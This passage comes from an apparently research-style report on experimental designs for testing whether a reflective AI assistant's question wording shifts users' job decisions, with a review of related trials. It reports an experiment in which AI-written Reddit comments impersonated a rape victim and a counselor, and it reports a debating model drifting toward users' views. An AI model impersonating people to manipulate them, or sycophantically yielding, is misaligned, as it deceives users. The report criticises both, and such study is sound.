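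The chatbot in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) worked in a similar way. It showed people a scenario, asked them related questions and then presented the options in one of two wordings, such as lives saved or lives lost. The researchers moved their comprehension questions to a later survey because these would have interrupted the conversation. A fixed regret question can interrupt too, for example if the user has just written "I wouldn't miss anything here". The software can skip such users, but it must do so before it picks a question, so that both arms exclude the same kinds of people.

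EGAP also advises researchers to change only the thing they want to study. One of the two regret questions pairs "missing" with staying, and the other pairs "losing" with leaving. If they lead to different conclusions, the cause could be the verb or the option that users picture. "What would you regret if you stayed?" and "What would you regret if you left?" would make a cleaner test because they differ in only one word.

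To test an instruction, the developer adds one of two versions of a line to the system prompt. One tells the assistant to ask mostly about what the user would gain by moving, and the other to ask mostly about what the user would leave behind. This is closer to a change a developer might make in practice, and it affects every question in the chat, but the model may not follow the instruction.

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which GPT-4o guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. The system prompt told the model to ask gently challenging follow-up questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2 percent of its turns. Under an earlier prompt that never mentioned challenge, the rate was 1.1 percent. The model was better at following a rule that can be checked by counting, keeping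 to a two-sentence limit in 72 percent of its replies. The two prompts went to different groups of people, and human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge (a kappa of 0.34). Still, with rates this low, there is little doubt that the instruction had almost no effect.

Newer models may follow instructions more closely, but the researcher should check this before recruiting hundreds of people. In a pilot with perhaps 100 conversations per version, coders who don't know which instruction the assistant had can mark each question as inviting reasons to stay, reasons to leave or neither. If the versions produce much the same questions, the full experiment would find no effect, and the researcher wouldn't learn whether questions matter.

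If the developer sells access to the underlying model, an outside auditor can build a test assistant on it and run either experiment, but the results might not hold for the product.

### Why later questions are part of the effect

After the fixed question, the two groups' conversations diverge. A user who answers "What would you regret losing if you left?" may mention a weekly dinner with friends, and the assistant may then ask about the friends. The wording led to this follow-up, so any influence the follow-up has on the user is part of the wording's effect.

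Comparing only conversations that went the same way, such as those with exactly one follow-up, can produce a false effect. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) explains that sorting people by something the treatment has changed can bias the comparison. Suppose that half the users in each arm are undecided and finish at 50 on the scale, while the other half have nearly decided to leave and finish at 80, whichever question they get. The "missing" question leads to a follow-up only with undecided users, but the "losing" question leads to one with everybody. Among conversations with a follow-up, the average conclusion is then 50 in the "missing" arm and 65 in the "losing" arm. The researcher would report a 15-point effect even though the choice of question did not change any user's conclusion.

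Nepal and colleagues ran into this problem in real data. The agent often asked participants to settle on one goal or strategy. In 15 percent of the 1,145 cases where participants replied, they didn't choose, and the agent almost always asked again. People who received more of these requests were more doubtful about their plans at the end, even after the researchers controlled for their initial doubt. But indecision leads to more requests and may also lead to more doubt, so Nepal and colleagues call pressure from the requests the most likely explanation and don't claim to have proved it.

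The main analysis should therefore compare everyone in one arm with everyone in the other, including users whose assistant ignored its instruction. To find out whether repeating a question matters, the researcher would have to randomize that too, by allowing the assistant to do it for half of the users in each arm and forbidding it for the rest.

### What should the researcher compare the questions with?

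A complete experiment has five arms:

| Arm | What the user does for about ten minutes | What the arm helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Missing" | Talks with the assistant, which asks "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" | The effect of the wording, by comparison with the "losing" arm |
| "Losing" | Talks with the assistant, which asks "What would you regret losing if you left?" | The effect of the wording, by comparison with the "missing" arm |
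| Static page | Writes answers to the same opening questions and one of the regret questions (half the arm gets each), with no replies | What the conversation adds |
| Writing alone | Writes about the decision on a blank page | What the questions add |
| No reflection | Watches a video or talks with an AI about something unrelated | How far people's ratings drift when they do nothing but mark the scale twice |

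The "missing" question has to be tested alongside its mirror image, the "losing" question, because there is no neutral question to compare it with. But the gap between these two arms can't show which question moved people, so the no-reflection arm is needed too. If users finish at 58 on average after the "missing" question and at 52 after the "losing" question, an average of 52 in the no-reflection arm would suggest that only the "missing" question had an effect. An average of 55 would suggest that both did.

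The static page keeps researchers from crediting the conversation with an effect that comes from the questions. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial with 517 people that compared an AI career coach, a written questionnaire on closely matched topics, and no support. Two weeks later, people with the coach had made more progress toward their goals than those without support, but not significantly more than those with the questionnaire. If the trial had compared only the coach with no support, the researchers could have concluded that people need a coach.

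A written form used as a comparison for a chat has to be matched to it carefully. In the career trial that Nepal and colleagues examined, people who answered nearly identical questions on a form wrote about 1,440 words on average, almost the same as those who talked with the agent, so a difference in outcomes is unlikely to come from how much people wrote. Li and colleagues turned the exercises in their assistant's prompt into three written questions and gave people the same seven minutes as in the chat.

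Their control group watched an unrelated video of the same length. The video matched the time spent but not the experience of talking with an AI, which may itself put people in a reflective or agreeable mood. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories, had its control groups talk with an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. For the job experiment, a conversation about pets seems better than one about the medical system, which might remind users of the health insurance that comes with one of the jobs.

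### Three measures of change

Let xᵢ be user i's pre-measure, yᵢ the same user's conclusion on the same scale, and n the number of users in an arm. Then:

net shift = Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)/n

absolute shift = Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|/n

change in spread = SD(y) − SD(x)

SD (standard deviation) measures how far people's ratings typically lie from the average. A positive net shift means a move toward leaving. A positive change in spread means users' ratings ended up further apart than they began.

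Suppose that four users start at 30, 40, 60 and 70, and that the researcher could see how the same four would respond to three different questions:

| | Conclusions | Net shift | Absolute shift | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 35, 45, 65, 75 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Question B | 15, 25, 85, 95 | +5 | 20 | +19.5 |
| Question C | 55, 65, 45, 55 | +5 | 20 | −8.7 |

An experiment that measured only net shift would find no difference between the three questions. Question A moves everyone slightly toward leaving. Question B moves the two users who leaned toward staying further that way and the other two strongly toward leaving. Question C moves every user away from their initial leaning, and three of them cross the middle. Questions B and C also have the same absolute shift, so only the change in spread distinguishes them.

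A small net shift can also hide a few large changes. A shift of 2.5 points could mean that everyone moved 2.5 points, or that one user in 20 moved 50 points and nobody else moved. The researcher should therefore publish the whole distribution of changes along with the averages.

Absolute shift is never zero in practice, because people who mark a scale twice seldom choose the same point. In Li and colleagues' trial, people who only watched the video still shifted by an average of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. An arm's absolute shift is hard to interpret until the researcher subtracts the shift in the no-reflection arm.

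### How many users does the experiment need?

The main comparison is between the net shifts in the "missing" and "losing" arms. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, d, in standard deviations of users' conclusions. If that standard deviation is 25 points on the 100-point scale, then d = 0.1 means 2.5 points. For a test at the usual 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of users in each arm is:

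n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

With d = 0.1, the answer is about 1,570 per arm. Much of the variation that makes this number so large comes from differences between users that existed before the chat, since some arrived nearly certain to leave and others nearly certain to stay. The pre-measure lets the researcher remove much of it. If r is the correlation between the pre-measure and the conclusion, a regression that includes the pre-measure reduces the number needed to:

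n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − r²)/d²

With r = 0.8, this gives about 565 per arm, a little over a third as many. Subtracting each user's pre-measure from their conclusion would help less (about 630 per arm). *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites research by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who found that measuring people more than once gave much the same results as comparing separate groups, with considerably more precision. Software companies use the same idea when they test new features, reducing random variation with data on users from before the test, as *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) describes.

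The companies' researchers also propose giving each user both versions in random order. That wouldn't work for a job decision, because someone who has spent ten minutes thinking about what they would miss will still have those thoughts in mind when asked the second question.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption that the researcher should check in the pilot. If it were only 0.6, the experiment would need about 1,000 users per arm. Frantzi and colleagues had up to 164 people in each arm of their voice experiment. Two arms of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations without a pre-measure, or 0.19 with a pre-measure that has a 0.8 correlation with the outcome.

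The five arms need not be the same size. If the researcher expects larger differences among the static-page, writing-alone and no-reflection arms, and only needs to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations there, about 140 users in each would be enough. With 565 in each of the two main arms, the total is about 1,550 people. With 565 users per arm, the experiment could detect a difference in spread between the "missing" and "losing" arms only if one spread were at least about 12 percent larger than the other.

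Asking about the conclusion in several ways can also reduce the number of users needed. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) shows that extra outcome measures make an estimate more precise, especially when each is reliable. Suppose 70 percent of the variation in a single rating reflects real differences between users and the rest is noise. For the average of three such ratings, the share would be 87.5 percent, and an experiment without a pre-measure would need a fifth fewer users. The extra questions should come after the chat, because asking them beforehand might prompt users to reflect too early.

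### Showing that the wording makes no real difference

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two questions lead to the same conclusions. With 100 users per arm and no pre-measure, even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to 0.28 standard deviations in either direction.

An equivalence test starts by assuming a difference at least as large as a chosen margin, such as 0.1 standard deviations, whereas a standard test starts by assuming no difference. The researcher runs two tests, one to see whether the data rule out a true difference of −0.1 or lower and the other to see whether they rule out +0.1 or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5 percent level, the researcher can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls between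 −0.1 and +0.1.

To have an 80 percent chance of passing both tests when the true difference is zero, the experiment needs a 90 percent chance of passing each one. The formula becomes:

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²(1 − r²)/margin²

With a margin of 0.1, the experiment needs about 1,710 users per arm, or about 620 with a pre-measure that correlates 0.8 with the outcome. These numbers assume that the wording has no effect. If the true effect is 0.05, the experiment needs about 4,950 users per arm, or 1,780 with the pre-measure, because the true difference is closer to the edge of the margin.

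In a very large experiment, a difference can be statistically significant and also fall within the margin. For example, if the margin is 0.1, an estimate of 0.05 with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.08 shows that the wording has an effect, but one smaller than the margin. Whether 0.1 is small enough to ignore is a judgment about users and their decisions. The developer should make it before seeing the data, when there is less temptation to choose a margin that fits the result.

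### One pair of questions can't speak for all of them

If the experiment finds that "missing" and "losing" lead to the same conclusions, the developer still doesn't know whether wording also makes no difference in questions about retiring, selling a house or moving in with a partner. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a small survey in which people rated two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing in different words, but only one pair got significantly different ratings. Generalizing from either pair would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

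Recruiting more people can't fix this. Suppose that the effect of wording varies from one pair of questions to another, with a standard deviation of τ. If the researcher tests K pairs and divides N users per wording among them, the standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √(τ²/K + 2(1 − r²)/N)

The second term shrinks as more people take part, but the first shrinks only with more question pairs. If τ = 0.1, r = 0.8 and N = 565, the standard error with one pair is 0.106. Even with a million users it would be 0.1, as large as the effect the researcher hopes to detect. With 10 pairs and N still 565, it falls to 0.048. With 30 pairs, about 765 users per wording give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1, or only about 25 people for each version of each question.

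The questions should also be a fair sample of those the assistant asks. A developer could draw 30 reflection questions at random from its logs and write a mirror image of each by a fixed rule, such as swapping the option the user is asked to imagine. An outside auditor could collect questions by putting many different decisions to the assistant. If the researcher instead chooses pairs because they look biased, the average effect will apply only to questions of that kind. The researcher must also decide in advance which version of each pair favors change, because otherwise arbitrary labels could make positive and negative effects cancel out.

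An experiment on instructions takes little extra work to collect a sample of questions, since the assistant writes new ones in every chat. But it tests only one pair of instructions, usually on one model, so the same instruction phrased differently might have a different effect.

### When the pre-measure changes the result

With the pre-measure, the experiment needs far fewer users, but marking a scale may start people thinking, or commit them to a number they later want to defend. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* gives an example of this kind of reactivity from trials that use pedometers to measure physical activity. Wearing a pedometer can encourage people to walk more, so if both groups wear one, the program under test looks less effective than it is. Similarly, if users in the no-reflection arm start weighing the job offer as soon as they see the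 scale, the experiment will underestimate the effect of reflection.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint of this. Its eight participants used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then to rate them again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. They also filled in a daily survey. One participant, a doctoral student, said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of its supportive replies.

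This is one person's account, but it complicates the study's main result, that participants' trust in the chatbot's answers fell between the two ratings (p = 0.045). The researchers attribute the changes to people trying out the advice and checking it elsewhere, and some participants described doing this. But everyone answered the surveys, so the researchers can't tell how much of the drop came from being asked. They also tested five kinds of rating, which gives about a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

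The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon introduced in 1949, can detect reactivity. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed studies that used it. Researchers randomly assign people to the treatment or the control condition, and give only half of each group the initial measurement. In the job experiment, the two wordings would take the place of treatment and control. The averages below are invented:

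| | Conclusion after "missing" | Conclusion after "losing" | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-measure | 56 | 52 | 4 |
| Without pre-measure | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Here the pre-measure reduced the measured effect of the wording to less than half of its effect on ordinary users, who don't mark a scale before they chat. A researcher who had given everyone the pre-measure would have reported an effect of 4 points.

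The design needs many users because it tests for an interaction, and half of the users have no pre-measure to reduce the random variation. Detecting that the pre-measure changes the effect of wording by 0.2 standard deviations takes about 535 users in each of the four groups. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes about 2,100 per group. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations for health trials, suggests investigating reactivity in a feasibility study or in a small study nested within the main trial. The developer could run the four groups once, with enough users to rule out a large distortion, and rely on the result for similar experiments.

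Other precautions are less demanding. Before the reflection exercise, Li and colleagues asked people only for their stance and saved every other question for later, because a longer survey might have prompted reflection. The researcher could also take the pre-measure several days before the chat, although it would probably correlate less with the conclusion. Without any pre-measure, the researcher can't tell whether the wording affects people who lean toward staying differently from those who lean toward leaving, because the chat may change which way they lean.

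### Following users up without losing them

Users may change their minds soon after a chat ends, so the researcher should ask again later where they stand and, after the offer expires, what they did. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected their second rating when a related email arrived. That timing makes sense for finding out what people think after acting on advice, but it is risky for comparing two wordings. If one wording led users to answer their employer sooner, that group would also get the follow-up sooner. Asking both groups at a fixed time, such as one week after the chat, avoids this problem.

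Many users will have left by the one-month follow-up. In the larger of the two studies that Nepal and colleagues examined, 122 of the 138 people assigned to the agent began a conversation, 107 had complete data at the end of the program and 89 had follow-up data a month later. At that rate, a researcher who needs 565 users at one month in each arm has to start with about 875 per arm.

Dropout does more harm if it differs between the arms. Suppose 565 users begin in each arm, and 65 leave the "losing" arm because thinking about their friends upsets them. If those 65 would have finished 20 points lower on average than the users who stayed, the average among those who stayed is 2.3 points higher than it would have been for all 565. With a standard deviation of 25, that is about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

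Li and colleagues lost about a fifth of their 1,465 recruits, at similar rates in all three arms. Similar rates are reassuring, but one arm could still lose mainly people who want to stay and another mainly people who want to leave. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments, suggests using the initial survey to compare people who continue with people who drop out. The researcher can also recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing users and report whether it holds.

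### Committing to an analysis in advance

With five arms, three measures of change and several dates, a researcher can easily find a statistically significant result by trying enough comparisons. To prevent this, the researcher should preregister the study by publishing the main comparison, the number of users, the equivalence margin and the rules for excluding people and handling missing answers before collecting data. For an assistant, the registration should also include the full system prompt and the exact model version, and the developer should keep both unchanged until the last user finishes.

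Exclusion rules need particular care. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports on a 2024 experiment whose authors discovered that the screening criteria in their paper didn't match those in their published analysis code. The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern while it evaluated their corrected results. The authors say the findings hold, and a political scientist at another university says he and his students reproduced them in two separate experiments. Even so, a registered script that applies the exclusions automatically would have prevented the mismatch, and readers could check the script in minutes.

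Researchers can commit to predictions even when the data already exist. Before opening the final survey data, Nepal and colleagues wrote down two predictions about people whom the agent had often pressed to decide, and they reported both, though neither came true.

### What should users know?

A developer could run the experiment by giving different users different versions of the assistant, but it should tell them, as a recent case shows. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments over four months. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

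According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that the study wouldn't have been feasible if they had told people about it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The team also used an AI to infer users' age, ethnicity and politics from their posts, and the prompt falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent". The researchers decided not to publish their results.

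Testing two regret questions is much milder, because users know they are talking with a program and it doesn't pretend to be anyone. But one of the forum moderators' main objections still applies. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the researchers had actively manipulated members, whereas earlier studies had only observed data. Unlike coding old conversations, which is observation within whatever permission users gave, assigning someone a question to see whether it pushes them toward leaving their job is manipulation, even if the researcher hopes to find no effect.

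Informing users about the experiment may spoil it less than researchers fear. *Out of the Loop Again* cites a study in which Mummolo and Peterson varied how much they told survey participants about the purpose of an experiment and found that it made little difference to the results. That finding comes from surveys, so it may not hold for personal conversations. The instructions in *Just the Facts* told people that they would be talking with an AI in a study of how humans and AI "can engage around complicated topics", which is true but vague. For a decision as serious as a job, users should also know that the study is about how an assistant's questions affect people's thinking, that different users will get different questions, who will read the conversation, and that they can stop at any time. The researcher needs to withhold only the two wordings.

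Some users will decline, so the results will describe only those who take part, and their answers may differ from other users' answers. The researcher can limit this problem by keeping the invitation short and asking for further permission only when it is needed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked participants to share their browsing history separately for each follow-up, and only for the period in question.

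The experiment ends with a debriefing, in which the researcher shows users both questions, explains which one they got and why, and invites them to reconsider. If the debriefing comes straight after the chat, the follow-up a week later measures the combined effect of the question and the explanation. But if it comes after the offer expires, a user may already have resigned because of a question that the researcher suspected of pushing them. One solution is to recruit only people who have at least two weeks left to decide, follow them up after one week, and debrief them the same day. Anyone who drops out before then should get the explanation immediately.

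## What have trials of reflective assistants with real users found?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this on an assistant's questions. The nearest trials compare a whole assistant with a page of text, a video or another assistant. They show that a short conversation with an assistant that recommends nothing can change people's ratings, sometimes in the same direction on average. They don't show how much of the change comes from the questions.

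Four trials are close enough to be relevant. Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, ran the largest, in which people reflected on a policy before discussing it in groups. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested three commercial models as "thinking partners" for people writing advice on a stranger's dilemma. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) compared two assistants that only asked questions, with users who were facing a big decision of their own. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a debating chatbot, not a reflective assistant, but it also measured how much the chatbot's own position changed.

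| Trial | People analyzed | Arms | Measure closest to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,173, in 391 groups | Talking with the assistant; the same exercise on a page; an unrelated video | Agreement with a policy, from 1 to 7 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Talking with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (one arm each); a fixed AI-written text | Weight given to personal over social values |
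| Tarvirdians and colleagues | 128 | An assistant that tracks the user's kinds of reasons; one with the same aims but no tracking | None (they measured the words users wrote and their ratings of the assistant) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 249 | A chatbot that argues the other side; the same chatbot with personal details about the user; a written statement of the other side | Agreement with a position on one of 50 contested topics |

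Jiang and colleagues give their total as 259, but their three arms add up to 249.

### Does a conversation move people more than a page?

Li and colleagues had their assistant help people say what they thought and why, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. People in the assistant arm also saw the page's three questions before chatting, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a conversation to the questions.

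After seven minutes, 30.1 percent of people in the assistant arm rated the policy differently than they had at the start, compared with 23.0 percent with the page and 17.4 percent with the video. The video figure is roughly the share who would have picked a different number anyway. The share was about 6 percentage points higher with the page than with the video, and another 7 points higher with the assistant. The percentages imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 0 to 11 points for the first difference and 1 to 13 for the second.

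Most of the changes were small. Only 13.8 percent of the assistant group moved between for, neutral and against, compared with 7.4 percent of the page group and 6.4 percent of the video group. The absolute shift averaged 0.42 points with the assistant, 0.30 with the page and 0.24 with the video. Li and colleagues report a standardized effect of 0.25 for the assistant against the page and 0.18 against the video. These two figures appear to be swapped, since the gap with the video is larger and the p-values would make sense if they were.

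The assistant modestly improved the discussions that followed, which was the trial's main aim. A language model scored each group's messages on qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had used the assistant scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had used the page. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

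In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, conversation also moved people more than text did. Participants read three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time, and wrote advice on each. One dilemma is close to the job offer in this report. Its writer could take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in a city that both partners like. Before writing their second piece of advice, three-quarters of the participants talked with a model for up to ten minutes. The rest read about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The system prompt told the models to help people reason without recommending anything, and it named no values.

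After each piece of advice, participants rated how much they resembled people in 19 short descriptions, from 1 to 6. Their answers give scores for four groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE, which includes success and status), conservation (CO, which includes security and tradition) and self-transcendence (ST, or concern for others). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores show what matters more to a person and not how generously they use the scale. They then calculated:

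personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE)/7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST)/10

The multipliers are the numbers of descriptions in each group, and a positive score means that personal values outweigh social ones. If M₁ and M₂ are an arm's average scores after the first and second tasks, the effect of a conversation is:

effect = (M₂ − M₁ with a model) − (M₂ − M₁ with the text)

The effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. All three were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, people who talked with a model typically spent 3.7 minutes longer on the task than people who read the text, so some of the effect may come from thinking for longer.

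Jiang and colleagues could not detect any advantage for conversation over reading a statement. They instructed GPT-4o to argue against whatever the participant believed. On a five-point scale, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.75 points after they read a statement of the opposing view, 0.87 after at least ten minutes of debate, and 0.93 when the chatbot also had details such as their age, occupation and earlier opinions. The difference between the first two has a 95 percent interval from about −0.22 to 0.46, so a moderate effect is still possible. A shift of 0.75 points on a five-point scale is not obviously small, though the researchers conclude that opinions barely shifted. The study had no control group that read nothing, so we can't tell how much of the shift was the ordinary variation that Li and colleagues saw in people who watched a video.

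### Did people move in the same direction?

Li and colleagues asked for a third rating after the group discussion. By then, ratings had moved from their starting points by almost the same amount in each arm: 0.73 points with the assistant, 0.76 with the page and 0.79 with the video. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant did not systematically steer people.

The smallest p-value for any pair of arms was 0.43, so the assistant is unlikely to have raised total movement by much more than 0.1 points. But these are absolute shifts, which could be identical even if the assistant had moved people in one direction and the video had moved some people one way and some the other.

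Over the whole session, people in all three arms moved against live facial recognition by the police (by 0.34 points on average) and against work requirements for Medicaid (by 0.33), and hardly moved on funding for public broadcasting. Li and colleagues report that the direction of change did not differ between arms. This is the right comparison, but the trial was too small to settle it, with only about 130 people per arm for each policy. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is plausible given their average size, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 points or more between two arms on one policy. The assistant could therefore have doubled the movement against facial recognition without producing a significant result. Combining the policies gives a larger sample, but a push against one policy could then cancel out a push in favor of another.

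Participants also gave their final rating after a ten-minute discussion with two other people. The discussion shifted ratings more than the assistant had, by 0.55 points in the assistant arm and 0.70 in the video arm. It could have erased a bias that the assistant introduced, or led the other arms to similar ratings in a different way. Someone considering a job offer may answer the employer without a discussion like this, so the net shift straight after the chat is more relevant to them. In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully designed neutral assistant could steer opinion unintentionally, and they call for open prompts and further audits.

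One published conversation shows how a question can favor one side. A participant supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who get help should contribute to society, then said that health is the main source of wealth. The assistant pointed out that people may need to be healthy before they can work and asked, "how does that interact with your principle". The participant found the reasoning somewhat circular, kept the same rating after the chat and lowered it by one point after the discussion. The question was fair and responded to what the participant had written, but it also contained an argument against the policy. An opponent of the policy would presumably have received a different question.

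The trial by Rahman and colleagues shows a common direction much more clearly. All three models moved people toward personal focus, by amounts that did not differ detectably. More than half of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the text arm as participants described themselves as more ambitious. Adjusted scores for concern for others fell, but mostly because people gave higher ratings overall, and participants did not describe themselves as much less caring.

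The researchers suggest that the models passed on their own leanings, because earlier audits had found that commercial models express the priorities of Western, educated and rich populations. This explanation may be right, but they did not code which values the models' replies emphasized. Talking through a dilemma with anyone might have the same effect.

Questions may have had little to do with it either. Every conversation began with the same ready-made message, in which the participant asked for the main things to weigh. The models therefore opened by listing considerations, which did much of the participants' thinking for them. These replies typically ran from 87 words (Gemini) to 191 (Claude).

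Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) on chatbots and value-driven decisions as evidence that a short exchange with a model can change people's preferences even when the model is prompted to be neutral. Frantzi and colleagues' non-directive voice assistant changed opinions about feminism too, so developers can't assume that telling a model to be neutral will keep it from influencing users.

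Although people who had used the same model moved in the same direction, their advice was no more similar than that of people who had read the text. An auditor who checked only whether users' writing was becoming uniform would therefore have missed the change in values. In Li and colleagues' trial, by contrast, opinions within each group drew closer during the discussion. The distance between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after the assistant, 0.45 after the page and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues report that each reduction was significant but give no test of the differences between arms.

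### How long did the shifts last?

In the third task of the trial by Rahman and colleagues, participants read a new dilemma and wrote advice without AI. On this task, the gaps between the conversation arms and the text arm were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, down from at least 0.31. The researchers describe the effect as temporary.

The evidence for a complete return is weaker than this comparison suggests. The conversation arms moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but about a third of the narrowing came from the text arm, which drifted 0.11 points the other way. Each gap also has a standard error of about 0.13 points, so a gap of 0.08 is compatible with a lasting effect of up to about 0.3, close to the original shift.

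The third task was also about a different person's problem. If a conversation changed how participants saw the job dilemma in particular, a questionnaire given after the family dispute task might not detect it. Most real users still face the same decision after they close the chat, so a researcher would have to ask about that decision again to find out whether the assistant's influence on it fades. Rahman and colleagues did not record whether the advice was to take the job or turn it down, so their trial can't show whether the change in values affected any recommendation, even for an hour.

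Stronger influence can last longer. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later. Neutral chats on another subject had no effect.

### Could users tell that they had been influenced?

Participants' opinions of the assistant were a poor guide to its influence. Rahman and colleagues had them rate the AI on seven measures, including likeability, trust and the quality of its responses. Together, the ratings explained only 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people moved, an amount that chance could easily produce (p = 0.13). With 150 people in the conversation arms, the trial could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.23. Participants also rated the fixed text almost as highly as the live models, although the live models moved them more.

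In Li and colleagues' trial, most people in the assistant arm agreed that it had remained neutral, that they had felt in control, and that it had helped them think more carefully. These answers help show whether people would want to use such an assistant, but they are weak evidence that it had no influence, because a user who feels in control may still have considered only what the assistant brought up.

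Participants' writing was more revealing. Rahman and colleagues found that the advice participants wrote shared more vocabulary with the replies they had received than with the same model's replies to another participant on the same dilemma. The difference was 5 to 7 percent of the distinct content words in the advice. The "adoption of terms" code is meant to record this kind of borrowing, and a program can count it without asking users anything. But the amount of borrowing did not explain how far a person's values moved, so it shows only that the conversation affected the writing.

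### The user also moves the assistant

In Jiang and colleagues' trial, the model changed its stated position more than participants changed theirs. After each debate, the model rated its position on the same five-point scale as the participant. Its rating had moved by an average of 1.19 points, compared with 0.87 for participants. In 44 of the 84 ordinary debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the model had moved toward the participant, and in 22 mainly because the participant had moved toward the model.

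The model moved 1.48 points on average when it had personal details about the user, and the researchers conclude that personalization amplified both the model's shifts and the users'. The users' shifts were only 0.06 points larger with personalization, a difference far too small to detect with about 83 people per arm. The model's were 0.29 points larger, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.62 in a simple comparison of the averages. Participants did not rate the personalized chatbot as significantly more sycophantic.

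The model had been told to defend a position, so its retreat does not show that a reflective assistant would do the same. It does suggest a check for experiments on wording. If one version of an assistant starts by asking what the user would gain by moving, and the user keeps talking about friends at home, the assistant may soon ask about friends too, and the two versions could end up asking much the same questions. A researcher who codes the questions turn by turn could see whether this happened. If it did, a small difference in conclusions would reflect wording that differed for only a few minutes.

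### What happens when the questions themselves differ?

Tarvirdians and colleagues came closest to comparing two sets of questions. Their 128 participants were making decisions such as whether to change jobs, move to a new city or have a child. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered questions from one of two assistants for at least ten turns. Both assistants used the same small language model, Phi-4, and neither gave advice.

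The adaptive assistant sorted each thought a user had expressed into one of three main kinds: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential (past experience). It recorded how many thoughts of each kind there were and how far the user had developed them. It then either asked about the most neglected kind, with a question from a prepared list, or wrote a follow-up about a thought the user had barely developed. The baseline assistant had instructions to broaden and deepen the user's reflection in the same way, but it kept no such record.

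People used fewer words associated with reasoning, such as words for causes, when writing for the adaptive assistant than for the baseline (by 0.51 standard deviations). They used more emotional words (by 0.35) and more words linked to intuition (by 0.24). Seventy-two percent agreed that the adaptive assistant's questions had helped them to combine "head, heart, and gut", against 44 percent for the baseline. Both groups were about equally likely to say that the questions had helped them to elaborate.

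This is decent evidence that an assistant's choice of questions changes what people write about. The result is unsurprising, though, since the prepared list includes "what does your heart want?" and anyone who answers that will use emotional words. The mix of decisions also differed somewhat between the arms, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06), and a person deciding whether to divorce may write more emotionally than one deciding whether to buy a house.

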